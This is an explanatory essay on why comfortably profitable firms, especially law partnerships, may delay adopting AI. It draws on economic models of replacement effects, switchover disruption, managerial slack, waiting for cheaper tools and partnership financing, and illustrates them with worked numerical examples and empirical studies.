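# Why profitable firms may delay adopting AI, and what that means for economic forecasts

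## The argument that success slows adoption

A forecast of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy depends on guesses about what AI systems will be able to do and how soon firms will use them. Some writers expect firms in finance, law and medicine to adopt AI slowly because they are already profitable and feel little need to change. If these writers are right, forecasts that assume AI's economic effects will soon follow its capabilities will be wrong.

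A hypothetical law partnership has twenty partners and bills clients $60 million a year for its lawyers' hours. It spends $24 million on salaries and $12 million on rent and other costs, which leaves $24 million in profit, or $1.2 million for each partner. A vendor now offers software that does a third of the firm's work. If the partners buy it, dismiss a third of their salaried staff and keep charging by the hour, revenue falls to $40 million and costs fall to $28 million. Profit falls by half, to $12 million, even though the software works perfectly. If clients would pay the old prices for work that now takes fewer hours, profit would instead rise to $32 million. The partners do not know how clients will react, and each can earn another $1.2 million by not buying the software.

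The argument gets from cases like this one to economic forecasts in four premises:

1. Many firms in finance, law and medicine are comfortably profitable.
2. High margins, capital-light ownership and client trust each slow adoption.
3. The delay spreads from firms to whole sectors, and it lasts long relative to the horizons of economic forecasts.
4. Forecasts leave the delay out.

Therefore, forecasts of AI's economic impact are unreliable.

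Adoption here means a firm's use of AI in at least one part of its business. A margin is the price of what the firm sells minus its cost. A capital-light firm earns mainly from people's work, holds few assets and pays out most of its profit, so a large project directly reduces the owners' income. Trust matters because much professional advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. Clients who cannot check the work tend to stay with people they know, which gives the firm less reason to change.

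Harrington (2026), a former large-firm lawyer, argues in *Show Me the Incentives* that most lawyers are responding sensibly to their incentives, because the risks of AI are immediate, the gains are distant, and the firms with most to lose from a new business model have the least reason to adopt it quickly. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar prediction in October 2024 for a different reason. In Marginal Revolution's *The uneven effects of AI on the American economy*, Cowen divided the economy by how easily an organisation can go out of business. Programming firms and media companies can fail fast, so they must adopt AI, while state universities, charities and much of health care can decline for decades without closing. Profit plays no part in Cowen's account, so a charity that barely breaks even can be as slow to adopt AI as a rich partnership, and a rich firm with dangerous rivals may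 adopt it quickly.

Kane (2026) states the conclusion about forecasts most bluntly. *Behavior is Blocking $1 Trillion of Services* predicts that slow changes in behaviour will make every confident forecast of AI's economic impact "look early". Kane writes for Novella, an insurance brokerage built around AI, whose business plan assumes the same thing. Kane attributes the delay mainly to habit and to the documents and rules that have grown up around old habits. These writers therefore agree that there will be a delay but disagree about its cause.

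The step from individual firms to whole sectors needs the most support. Even if the twenty partners wait, other firms may adopt AI. Harrington expects firms built around AI to offer flat fees and win particular tasks that clients already find slow and expensive. High margins should attract such entrants (firms new to a market). The profits of incumbents (firms already established there) do not keep entrants small, so the delay can hold back a whole sector only if something else does, such as licensing rules or clients' reluctance to switch firms. In some economic models, an incumbent gains less than an entrant from the same innovation. These models explain why the incumbent hesitates, but they do not show whether adoption across the market is delayed as a result.

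"Unreliable" is also imprecise, because some forecast errors can be corrected. If profitable firms delay by a fairly regular amount, a forecast that ignores the delay will predict adoption too early, and the forecaster can correct it by moving the dates later. The forecast is unreliable in a more serious sense only if the delay varies unpredictably. A forecast based on the pace at which earlier technologies spread already accounts for some of the delay, since comfortable incumbents were also reluctant to adopt computers and electricity.

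### From buying a tool to passing on the savings

Much of the dispute over whether firms are slow to adopt AI comes from people looking at different events. Suppose the partnership buys a licence for every lawyer in January, and by April the junior lawyers are using the software for first drafts. The firm has adopted AI, but it still puts the same number of people on each case and bills much as before. It would begin to redesign its work when one senior lawyer using the software took over what a team of four used to do. Clients would save money only if the bill then fell. Depth of use means how far AI has changed a firm's workflows, staffing or prices, and in April the partnership's depth of use is still very low.

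Management research found this pattern long before AI. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which most failures come after an organisation has decided to adopt a technology, while it is putting it into practice. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in established firms, takes a similar lesson from older work on general-purpose technologies, which found that firms get value from them only after experimenting, investing further and reorganising. How widely a firm uses AI also matters, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses US Census Bureau data to separate whether a firm uses AI at all from which of its departments use it and for which of their workers' tasks.

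Recent reporting is consistent with this argument. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes a dinner of personnel executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. A workplace consultant told Peck that individuals report gains that their companies cannot find in their own results. These are anecdotes, and several come from consultants who sell help with reorganisation. However, Taylor (2026), in *Future of law*, also reports that wide uptake among lawyers has not yet led to real transformation.

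A firm can be early at one of these steps and late at another. Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-grossing law firm, is reportedly spending about $500 million of its own revenue on AI that it will own outright, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The scrambled competitive map* (2026). This counts against the view that rich partnerships will not invest. But according to the same essay, the firm is raising its rates, so clients have not yet received lower prices. American hospitals are an older example. With about $30 billion of federal incentives, nearly all of them installed electronic health records within a decade, but by Kane's account doctors ended up with more paperwork.

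Even a thorough redesign may leave clients no better off. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes a lawyer's outputs, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. The outcome of a lawsuit depends on how well each side does relative to the other. If AI makes motions cheaper for both parties, both can file more of them and reach the same settlement for the same money. The paper cites the exchange of documents before trial as a precedent. Digital search could have made this exchange cheaper, but the volume of documents grew and lawyers used the process to run up their opponents' costs. The paper admits that the evidence on this is thin.

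These distinctions determine which forecasts are wrong. If the partnership does the same work with fewer people and doesn't lower its fees, output per worker rises, so a forecast of higher productivity may be right even though a forecast of cheaper legal services is wrong.

### The S-shaped curve

Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology through a population of users. In *Adoption of New Technology* (2003), Hall and Khan describe it as the sum of many separate decisions in which users weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. The share of firms using a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

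One explanation is that firms learn from their neighbours. Suppose one firm in a town of a hundred firms uses a tool, and each year every user tells one other randomly chosen firm, which then adopts it. The number of users roughly doubles each year at first, from one to two to four, and few people notice. Near the halfway mark, about twenty firms join in a year. After that, most users tell firms that already have the tool, so growth slows.

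The same curve can arise when every firm knows about the tool from the start, because firms differ in how much they would gain and the cost of adopting falls over time. The few firms with the most to gain adopt first, a large middle group follows, and a few firms adopt last. According to the success argument, profitable incumbents are among the last. They already know about the software, so more publicity will not make them adopt sooner, but a rival that undercuts their prices might.

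Early in adoption, an observer therefore can't tell much from how rare use still is, because fast and slow diffusion both begin that way. Purchases of AI and the redesign of work around it also follow separate curves, and purchases may be near the top of theirs while redesign is still near the bottom.

The effect on a forecast depends on the adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming available and coming into use. A two-year lag barely changes a ten-year forecast, but a fifteen-year lag could make almost all of it wrong. Kane points out that cash machines worked in 1967 but became Americans' usual way of banking only in the mid-1980s. However, Kane chose precedents that support the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that AI coding assistants take one to four years from release to spread among software developers.

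### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of deployment

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, for example that by a certain year one will draft a merger agreement as well as an experienced lawyer. A deployment forecast predicts how widely and deeply AI will be used and what the economic effects will be, such as what share of merger agreements AI will draft and how the fees for them will change. The success argument does not affect capability forecasts, and it could be entirely correct even if AI improves faster than anyone expects.

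Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, have done most to press this distinction. They see a long causal chain between a gain in capability and a change in society. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their chain from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool en masse. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, splits diffusion again into early adoption and adaptation, and gives each stage its own yardstick. Benchmarks measure models, and trials of how much a product helps its users measure products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic statistics show whether organisations have adapted. A high benchmark score is thus evidence about the start of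 the chain only. (Narayanan and Kapoor use "deployment" more narrowly, for putting a capability into a product that people can reach, and so insist that deployment is not diffusion.)

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a small piece of evidence that forecasts of technical progress can be accurate when forecasts of its social effects are not. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects were, overall, wrong even in direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the latter point. The example covers only one forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor are his opponents in the debate.

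Others doubt that the gap will last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts the "slow diffusion" position, in which approval, liability and reorganisation delay adoption however capable AI becomes, with the view that advanced systems could learn on the job and overcome the barriers to their own adoption. The second view is persuasive for some obstacles, since a system that can connect itself to a firm's old databases removes the cost of connecting it. It is less persuasive for the partnership that fears halving its income, because a better tool takes away more billable hours. But such a tool can also help an entrant offer the same service with far fewer people, and the partners may then have to adopt AI too.

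### Other causes of delay

A firm with no profits to protect may still have good reasons to wait to adopt AI. AI makes errors, and in some work they take a long time to discover. Kane notes that faulty code often fails at once, whereas an accountant's mistake may be found in a tax audit two years later. Harrington lists professional hazards for lawyers, including breaches of confidentiality and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

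Regulation also delays adoption. American states forbid practising law without a licence, and Curl and colleagues find it unclear how those rules apply to AI. They note that LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice since 2011. In medicine, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, systems that match human diagnosis in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. Liability can stop a project even where no rule forbids it. Peck reports that banks are holding back partly because they might have to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer did not want.

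Poor data and the cost of integration are more ordinary obstacles. *Vibe Excel and the Future of White-Collar Work*, an investor's account of testing AI in spreadsheets, found the models capable enough for much financial work. But the tools need a firm's internal data, which may be incomplete or scattered across old systems. They must also fit the firm's house style and review procedures, and reviewers struggle to trace how an AI edit has changed a financial model. The post also mentions long purchasing cycles and managers who want to protect their headcount.

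*More than plug and play* (2026), a Cambridge report, found that firms with better management scores were more likely to adopt AI, though the same practices did not predict the adoption of robots or specialised equipment.

Slow adoption in a profitable sector does not prove that profits caused the delay. A very profitable bank, for example, may keep AI agents away from customers' accounts only because it is worried about liability. The cause matters to forecasters because it affects how long the delay will last. Better models should shorten a delay caused by AI errors. A delay caused by licensing rules may last until a legislature or court acts, and one caused by comfortable profits may last until clients or rivals make waiting expensive.

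Comparing more profitable firms with less profitable ones will not by itself show whether profit slows adoption, because well-run firms may be both more profitable and quicker to adopt. Profitable firms could therefore adopt sooner on average even if profit itself held them back. A comparison within one firm would be better evidence. Suppose the partnership does some work for fixed fees and some by the hour, with the same lawyers, software and regulator. Saving hours raises its profit on the fixed-fee work and cuts its revenue on the hourly work. If the partnership adopts AI much sooner for the fixed-fee work, the profit from hourly billing is probably slowing adoption, provided the two kinds of work are equally easy to automate. Often they will not be, since firms tend to fix fees for their most routine work.

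## How high margins can make waiting pay

A firm with high margins may have four separate reasons to delay adopting AI. People who predict delay often conflate them, though margins play a different part in each. A new tool may replace profit that the firm already earns. Switching to the tool may interrupt sales, which costs more when each sale earns more. Weak competition may let managers tolerate waste, including ignoring a good tool. The tool may also be cheaper and better next year.

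### The replacement effect

Suppose a monopolist earns $100,000 a year from a product, and a new process would raise that to $130,000. The monopolist would gain $30,000 a year by adopting it. An outsider who could use the same process to take over the market would gain the full $130,000, so the outsider has more reason to pay for the process or invent it. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this comparison in 1962. Economists now call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because part of the new profit only replaces the old.

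Arrow's result depends on strict assumptions. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, notes that Arrow's monopolist faces no competition, that one inventor holds a perfect and permanent right to the invention, and that the invention is a cheaper way of making an existing product. The result can reverse when the invention is a new product. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist that sells the old and new products side by side can have a stronger incentive to innovate than a competitor would, but only if the new product is better than the old one. Cheap automated advice sold alongside a premium service would usually be the worse product, so this exception would not apply.

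*Creative Disruption* (Clement, 2008) explains Arrow's argument through sales volume. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling less, so it has fewer units on which to save money. If a process saves $10 a unit, it is worth $600 to a monopolist selling 60 units and $1,000 to a competitive industry selling 100, while the cost of installing it may be the same. This difference disappears if customers buy the same amount at any price. A company defending a large lawsuit comes close to being such a customer, since it needs a lawyer whether fees are high or low.

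The law partnership that feared losing half its income faces a replacement effect in a broad sense, but it would lose that income because it bills by the hour. A firm that charged fixed prices could have equally high margins without fearing that loss.

### Switchover disruption

Arrow assumed that a firm can bring in a new technology smoothly. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, dropped that assumption. A switchover disruption is a temporary loss of output or rise in cost while a firm changes to a new technology. The paper cites Japanese steelmakers, whose productivity fell by 14% when they changed to a new type of furnace. Clement adds the case of Boeing, which asked its suppliers to assemble large sections of the 787 Dreamliner before shipping them. The suppliers fell behind, so Boeing was late delivering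 planes that airlines had already ordered.

The model starts with an incumbent whose rivals use the same technology but pay an extra cost on every unit, such as a tariff or a shipping charge. The incumbent can charge just under the rivals' total cost and keep every customer. If the extra cost is $20 a unit, the incumbent's margin is about $20 a unit.

A new technology then becomes available. It will eventually lower the incumbent's production costs, but at first it raises them, and they fall as the firm learns. If the early costs are higher than the rivals' costs, the incumbent loses its customers until it catches up, and it loses its margin on every missed sale. If the early costs rise by less than the margin, the incumbent keeps its customers but earns less for a while, and this loss is the same size whether the margin is high or low. In this model, with demand fixed, a high margin therefore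 discourages adoption only if the firm loses sales by switching. Holmes and colleagues show that the result also holds when only the customers who can most easily leave do so.

A small example makes the size of the effect clear. A firm makes one sale a month for 24 months. Switching to a new tool stops sales for three months and then cuts the cost of each of the remaining 21 sales by $10. The firm saves 21 × $10 = $210 and gives up its margin on three sales:

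net gain = $210 − 3 × margin

The firm gains $150 by switching if its margin is $20 but loses $30 if its margin is $80, even though the tool and the savings are the same. It breaks even at a margin of $70. If the firm could switch without losing any sales, and its customers bought the same number of units regardless, it would save $10 on every sale and its margin would not affect the gain from switching.

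The disruption can cost more than this. The losses come before the savings, so a firm that puts more weight on early income will be more reluctant to adopt. Customers who go elsewhere may not come back. If the firm loses two more sales this way, the net gain becomes $190 minus five times the margin, and the break-even margin falls from $70 to $38. The firm may also commit to a technology that turns out to be worse than the old one. Denver's airport, for example, took ten years to abandon a baggage system that had been a mistake.

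### When a rival could get the technology first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982. Arrow assumed that if the incumbent did not have the technology, nobody would. Gilbert and Newbery considered an incumbent who knows that a rival will take the technology if it does not. Suppose the incumbent earns $100,000 as the only seller, and each firm would earn $30,000 if the rival entered the market. The rival will bid up to $30,000 for the technology. The incumbent will bid up to $70,000, because that is how much it would lose if the rival won. The incumbent therefore buys the technology to protect its profit, and may buy it even if it never uses it.

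In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that this result depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If firms can trade patents, an entrant that develops technology more efficiently than the incumbent always wins the race.

Holmes and colleagues added switchover disruption to Gilbert and Newbery's contest. In their version an outside inventor auctions the exclusive right to a technology, and customers buy a fixed amount. The outcome depends on how long the disruption lasts compared with the period afterwards when costs are lower than before. For an incumbent with a small margin:

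- If the disruption is shorter than the period of savings, the incumbent wins the auction, and a higher margin makes it bid more.
- If the disruption is longer than the period of savings but less than twice as long, the incumbent still wins, but a higher margin makes it bid less.
- If the disruption is more than twice as long as the period of savings, a rival wins.

For a technology that lasts 24 months, the disruption must therefore last more than 12 months for a higher margin to lower the incumbent's bid, and more than 16 months for a rival to win. Holmes and his co-authors accept that this is a long time, but note that a shorter disruption is enough if firms discount future income or lose customers permanently.

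These thresholds apply while the margin is smaller than the saving, so that a rival with the technology could eventually take the incumbent's customers. In the 24-month example the saving is only $10 a sale and the margins are $20 and $80. A rival with the tool would still have higher costs than the incumbent. It could not take the customers, but it could force the incumbent to cut its price by $10 once its own three-month disruption was over. The incumbent's total profit over the 24 months would be:

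| Who uses the tool | Margin of $20 | Margin of $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $480 | $1,920 |
| Only the incumbent | $630 | $1,890 |
| Only a rival | $270 | $1,710 |
| Both | $420 | $1,680 |

Adoption is much more attractive when a rival could get the tool instead. At the $80 margin, the incumbent loses $30 by adopting a tool that nobody else would use, but gains $180 by adopting one that would otherwise go to a rival. It would do better still by buying the exclusive rights and shelving the tool, which preserves the original $1,920. Holmes and his co-authors prove that if shelving a technology is ever the incumbent's best choice, it is the best choice at every margin above a certain level.

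### AI tools that anyone can buy

Neither contest describes the market for AI very well. A law firm cannot buy the exclusive right to a general-purpose AI model, because the vendor wants to sell it to every other law firm too. Adopting the tool therefore does not keep it from rivals. In the example, the incumbent chooses between a market in which only a rival uses the tool and one in which both do. At a margin of $20, adopting raises its profit from $270 to $420, a gain of $150. At a margin of $80, adopting lowers its profit from $1,710 to $1,680, a loss of $30. The gain and the loss are the same as in the original example with no rival. When the vendor sells to everyone, the incumbent has no reason to outbid a rival, but it still bears the cost of disruption.

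An incumbent that builds its own AI system from its private records can keep the system from rivals. Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies better to this case, and it may help explain why Kirkland & Ellis is paying for AI that it will own outright.

A high margin makes waiting pay only when customers would stay with the incumbent even after a rival had cut its costs. Suppose instead that the incumbent's margin is only $5, less than the $10 that the tool saves, so a rival with the tool can take all the incumbent's customers. An incumbent that does not adopt earns $15 in the first three months and then nothing, while one that adopts earns $5 on each of 21 sales, or $105. The gain from adopting is $90. At a margin of $9 it would be $162, so in this range a higher margin gives the incumbent more reason to adopt.

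Many AI tools can also run beside the old process. A lawyer can try a drafting tool on one contract and write the next by hand, without the firm turning away any clients. If no sales are at risk, the size of the margin doesn't matter, so under the switchover model profitable firms have no reason to buy AI later than others. Redesigning work around AI, however, can put sales at risk. If a fully booked lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour spends 40 hours learning a new way of working, the firm loses $40,000 in fees, though it would lose nothing if the lawyer had otherwise been idle. The firm could also lose a client because of a mistake during the changeover.

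The model therefore predicts that profitable firms will buy AI readily but redesign their work slowly. That is consistent with reports of wide but shallow use, though AI errors and regulation could produce the same pattern. Holmes and colleagues also doubt that firms can avoid disruption by running pilot projects. A pilot in one team may go well because everyone else still works in the old way, so the firm learns little about what will happen when the people who check, bill for and sign off the work must change too.

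### Slack

The firms in all these models are trying to make as much money as they can. But when competition is weak, a firm can tolerate slack, meaning inefficiency it could avoid. In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein argued that firms often produce far less than they could with the same people and equipment. One of his examples was a pair of neighbouring oil refineries in Egypt. For years one produced about twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers at the weaker refinery began to improve it with the same workforce.

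A slack firm would profit from adopting AI but does not get round to it. Its managers would have to learn the tool, argue with colleagues and perhaps dismiss some of them, while most of the extra profit would go to the owners. With a comfortable margin, the firm can survive for years without adopting AI, whereas in a competitive market it might go bankrupt if it delayed too long.

An outsider would find it hard to tell slack from a sensible fear of disruption, because in both cases a profitable firm puts off adopting AI. But if a vendor could install a tool without interrupting work, a firm that had feared disruption should buy it, while a slack firm might still not bother.

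Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested how managers behave when a hostile takeover is less of a threat. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare factories in the same place whose owners had different protection. At the protected companies, wages rose, managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. This is good evidence that some managers avoid difficult changes when they have the freedom to do so.

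Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that after the same laws, operating performance fell significantly in industries with little competition but not in competitive ones. Some legal scholars and economists dispute this line of research because other takeover laws and court rulings changed at about the same time. The research also concerns companies with outside shareholders. In a partnership, the people who would have to change their work own the firm, so they get both the profit and the trouble of changing.

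### Waiting for a cheaper tool

A firm may also wait because AI is improving and getting cheaper so quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

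Falling prices justify waiting only until a tool costs less than it saves. Suppose a tool saves a firm $10,000 a month in wages and costs $13,000 a month to run, and that its price falls 13-fold over the next year, to $1,000 a month. The firm should wait until the price drops below $10,000 and then start. It gains nothing by waiting for the $1,000 price, because customers who started earlier will get that price too.

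Waiting longer makes sense when adopting AI requires a large one-time cost that the firm cannot recover, such as connecting AI to old databases or retraining staff. If setting up a tool costs $200,000 today and will cost $50,000 next year, a firm saves $150,000 on setup by waiting, but it gives up what the tool would have saved it during that year. If the tool would have saved $10,000 a month, the firm gives up $120,000 and should wait. At $15,000 a month, it gives up $180,000 and should start now.

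Uncertainty gives waiting extra value, which economists call the option value of waiting. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and is equally likely to be worth $180,000 or $40,000. A firm that starts now gains $10,000 on average. A firm that first watches others try it can go ahead only if the project turns out to be worth $180,000. It then has an even chance of gaining $80,000 and otherwise gains nothing, for an average of $40,000 before any cost of delay. The firm should wait unless the delay would cost it more than $60,000 in the good case.

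A firm's ability to wait depends on whether a rival can take its customers in the meantime. Its margin isn't part of these calculations. A firm with loyal clients loses little by waiting, whatever it earns from them, but one with high margins could lose a great deal if its clients are willing to switch. High margins and patience may therefore occur together because weak competition produces both.

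Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level and by 32% a quarter two years later. A firm waiting for a particular ability to get cheaper therefore has less and less reason to wait. A firm that always wants the best model may not see its costs fall at all, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Both estimates cover the cost of running AI, but the case for a long wait depends mostly on the cost of installing it, which may be falling much more slowly.

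### What firms did when competition arrived

If protection from competition delays adoption, firms should adopt technology faster after losing that protection. The best-known test comes from iron ore. For nearly a century, mines in the United States and Canada were the only suppliers to steel plants around the Great Lakes. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) found that output per worker at the North American mines, which had changed little in the previous decade, doubled within a few years. Most of the improvement came from changing work rules that had required the mines to employ more people than they needed and had left equipment idle.

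A single industry's improvement during one crisis could have many causes, so Galdon-Sanchez and Schmitz (2002), in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, compared iron ore producers in several countries after the world steel market collapsed. Output per worker typically rose by 50% to 100% where mines were in danger of closing, and little or not at all elsewhere.

The mines could have changed their work rules years earlier. Holmes and colleagues argue that they held back because the union would probably have gone on a long strike, which would have been very expensive while ore prices were high. Once prices fell, a strike cost much less. Slack also explains these facts, since managers who prefer a quiet life would be expected to tolerate overstaffing. The iron ore case is strong evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but it cannot show whether slack or the cost of a strike had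 slowed it.

American cement makers had a similar experience. They faced little foreign competition until imports surged in the mid-1980s, eventually reaching as much as 30% of domestic production. The industry's total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) had been falling, but it began to grow after the makers changed their work rules. Clement lists other studies that point the same way. George Symeonidis found that cartels had held down output per worker in Britain before the country banned them in the late 1950s. But efficiency improved only modestly when American states replaced regulated electricity monopolies with markets.

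Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, followed firms in many industries across twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007, while imports from China were growing rapidly. Firms under threat may differ from others in ways that also affect their use of technology, so the researchers looked at a change in competition that the firms had not caused. When China joined the World Trade Organization, Europe had to remove its limits on imports of Chinese textiles and clothing. Firms whose products had been under much tighter limits faced a larger shock, and they increased their patenting, use of computers and productivity more than other makers did. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that Chinese competition accounted for about 14% of the improvement in European firms' technology between 2000 and 2007. Roughly half of that came from firms upgrading and half from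 jobs moving to firms that were already more advanced.

By contrast, Autor and colleagues (2020) found in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* that American manufacturers more exposed to Chinese imports produced fewer patents. Competition may encourage firms to adopt existing technology while discouraging invention, because it reduces the profit that pays for research. The results on adoption are more relevant to firms that buy AI from a vendor.

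Nearly all this evidence concerns goods that foreign rivals can ship. A Brazilian mine could sell ore in Chicago, but a Brazilian lawyer cannot simply appear in an Illinois court. The studies support the claim that protected firms adopt late and then catch up quickly under pressure, but they do not show that comparable pressure will reach law, medicine or finance. They also measure changes in competition, and high margins do not always mean weak competition, because a firm can earn them in a competitive market by being better than its rivals.

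### Hard disk drives and the innovator's dilemma

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen gave another explanation of why successful firms fall behind. He drew heavily on the makers of hard disk drives, who repeatedly lost ground when smaller drives appeared. The early small drives held less data, so the established makers' best customers did not want them. New firms sold them to buyers who cared more about size, such as makers of small computers. By the time the small drives had improved enough for the original customers to want them, the new firms were ahead.

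In Christensen's account, incumbents fail because their managers listen to their best customers and invest where they expect the largest return, as good managers usually do. A small new market attracts little of that investment because it cannot add much to a large firm's sales. This differs from the replacement effect, in which the incumbent understands the new product's prospects but does not want to compete with itself. It also differs from slack, because Christensen's managers may be working very hard.

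Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured how much the replacement effect mattered in the same industry. Igami used data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate a model in which firms decide when to introduce a new generation of drives. Incumbents in the model have a reason to wait because new drives take sales from their old ones, but they also want to get ahead of entrants. Their costs may also differ from entrants' costs. Igami found that incumbents innovated less than entrants, even though they had strong reasons to get ahead and much lower costs. The loss of sales from their own older drives explained at least 57% of the gap.

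This is the most direct evidence that existing profits can slow a firm down even when rivals are free to move first. It is weaker evidence than a natural experiment, because the 57% depends on Igami's model of how firms make decisions. The incumbents were also developing and selling a new product that could draw customers from their old one, whereas a bank that uses AI to process the same loans more cheaply need not lose any customers for its existing loans.

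Christensen's broader theory has not held up as well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* describes a test in which Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh consulted experts on 77 cases from Christensen's books. Only seven fitted all four main elements of the theory. Many firms in the other cases had faced problems that no manager could easily have solved, such as the high cost of past commitments.

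In the disk drive industry, small drives spread despite incumbents' reluctance, because entrants made them instead. An analyst in the 1980s who looked only at the leading manufacturers would have expected the change to come later than it did.

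## Partnerships and other firms that hold little capital

Most law firms belong to the partners who work in them, and those partners cannot sell their stake to an investor. They may vote down an investment that would make the firm richer because they expect to leave before it pays off, even if it would not replace any of their existing profit or interrupt sales. Most of the large disk drive makers, by contrast, had outside shareholders who could sell their shares at any time.

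### How partners finance a firm

A new partner usually pays money into the firm, which credits it to the partner's capital account. Ellerman (2025) explains how the account works in *Why 'Fair Market Valuations' are Inappropriate for Employee-Owned Firms and Partnerships*. Each year the firm adds the partner's share of the profit and subtracts whatever the partner withdraws. If a partner pays in $300,000, earns $1.2 million in the first year and withdraws $1.15 million, the account holds $350,000. A partner who leaves gets the balance, usually with interest, but no payment for the firm's reputation or its future profits.

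The size of a partner's account affects neither their votes nor their share of the profit, so Ellerman classes the account as a kind of debt that the firm owes the partner. Ellerman defends this arrangement on the grounds that future partners have their own claim on future profits and should not have to buy it from people who have left. But the arrangement also means that departing partners give up all later returns on the firm's investments.

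The capital that partners contribute is small compared with their pay. The ABA Journal's *Law firms consider increasing capital contributions by equity partners* gives Wells Fargo figures for 2023, when the 100 highest-grossing American firms required capital averaging 23% of a partner's annual pay and the next hundred required about 19.5%. At the law partnership with twenty partners earning $1.2 million each, 23% would total about $5.5 million, or roughly one month's revenue.

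Partners can contribute more capital when they want to. Borman reports in *Big Law's Capital Squeeze Sees Partners Pay Up, Firms Power On* that 18 of the 200 largest American law firms made capital calls in 2024, asking their partners for extra money. Two-thirds of the 18 gave technology as one reason.

### The horizon problem

Suppose an investment costs each partner 100 now and returns each of them 30 a year from year two through year eleven. A partner who stays through year eleven gets 300 and votes yes, while one who leaves after year three gets only 60 and votes no. Economists call this the horizon problem. Ignoring interest, a partner must stay through year five to come out ahead, or through year six if the money could earn 10% a year elsewhere.

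A partner's departure date would matter much less if the partners owned tradable shares. An owner who left after year three could sell the right to the eight remaining payments of 30. A buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay about 160 for them, so the owner would end up with about 220 instead of 60.

When partners vote on an investment, those who plan to leave soon can block it even if it would benefit the group as a whole. Suppose eleven of the twenty partners expect to leave after year three and the other nine expect to stay. Together they would pay 2,000 and get back 3,360, but they would reject the investment by eleven votes to nine. If the firm required a two-thirds majority, seven partners close to retirement could block it.

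Aktagon's *The Structural Barriers to AI Lawyers*, an unsigned blog post, goes further and says that every senior lawyer in a partnership has a veto. That is an exaggeration, since many firms decide by majority or leave such matters to a management committee. More plausibly, the post says that a firm of 200 lawyers may have a head of technology with real authority, while in a firm of 20 the job tends to fall to a partner who is busy practising law.

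Few partners know exactly when they will leave, which makes the problem less severe. A partner with a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year can expect to receive about 158 from the investment and should vote for it. With a one-in-five chance, that amount falls to about 86. So a firm may approve the investment if its membership is stable, even though some partners will lose money on it, but may reject it if partners often move to rivals.

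The partners could also borrow the money. If a bank lent the firm 100 per partner at 8%, and the firm repaid about 16 a year from year two, a partner who left after year three would be about 28 ahead. Partners would then pay for the benefits in the years they received them. But banks prefer to lend against assets they can seize and sell, and they can't do that with better-trained staff.

Accounting also makes the horizon problem much worse for training and redesign than for buildings. If the firm buys an office, the office stays on its books, and a departing partner's account still reflects most of what it cost. Money spent on training lawyers or redesigning their work normally counts as an expense straight away, so it comes out of this year's profit even though the benefits may last a decade.

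Jonathan Molot, a law professor at Georgetown, blames this way of financing firms for their "short-termism". The ABA Journal's *Law firm 'short-termism' could be cured with nonlawyer ownership, law prof argues* reports that he thinks outside funding would encourage firms to invest in younger lawyers and try alternatives to hourly billing. Molot co-founded Burford Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, so he has a commercial interest in opening law firms to outside investors. His argument is about incentives and includes no measure of how many good investments partners turn down. Partners clearly approve some long-term investments, such as opening offices in new cities.

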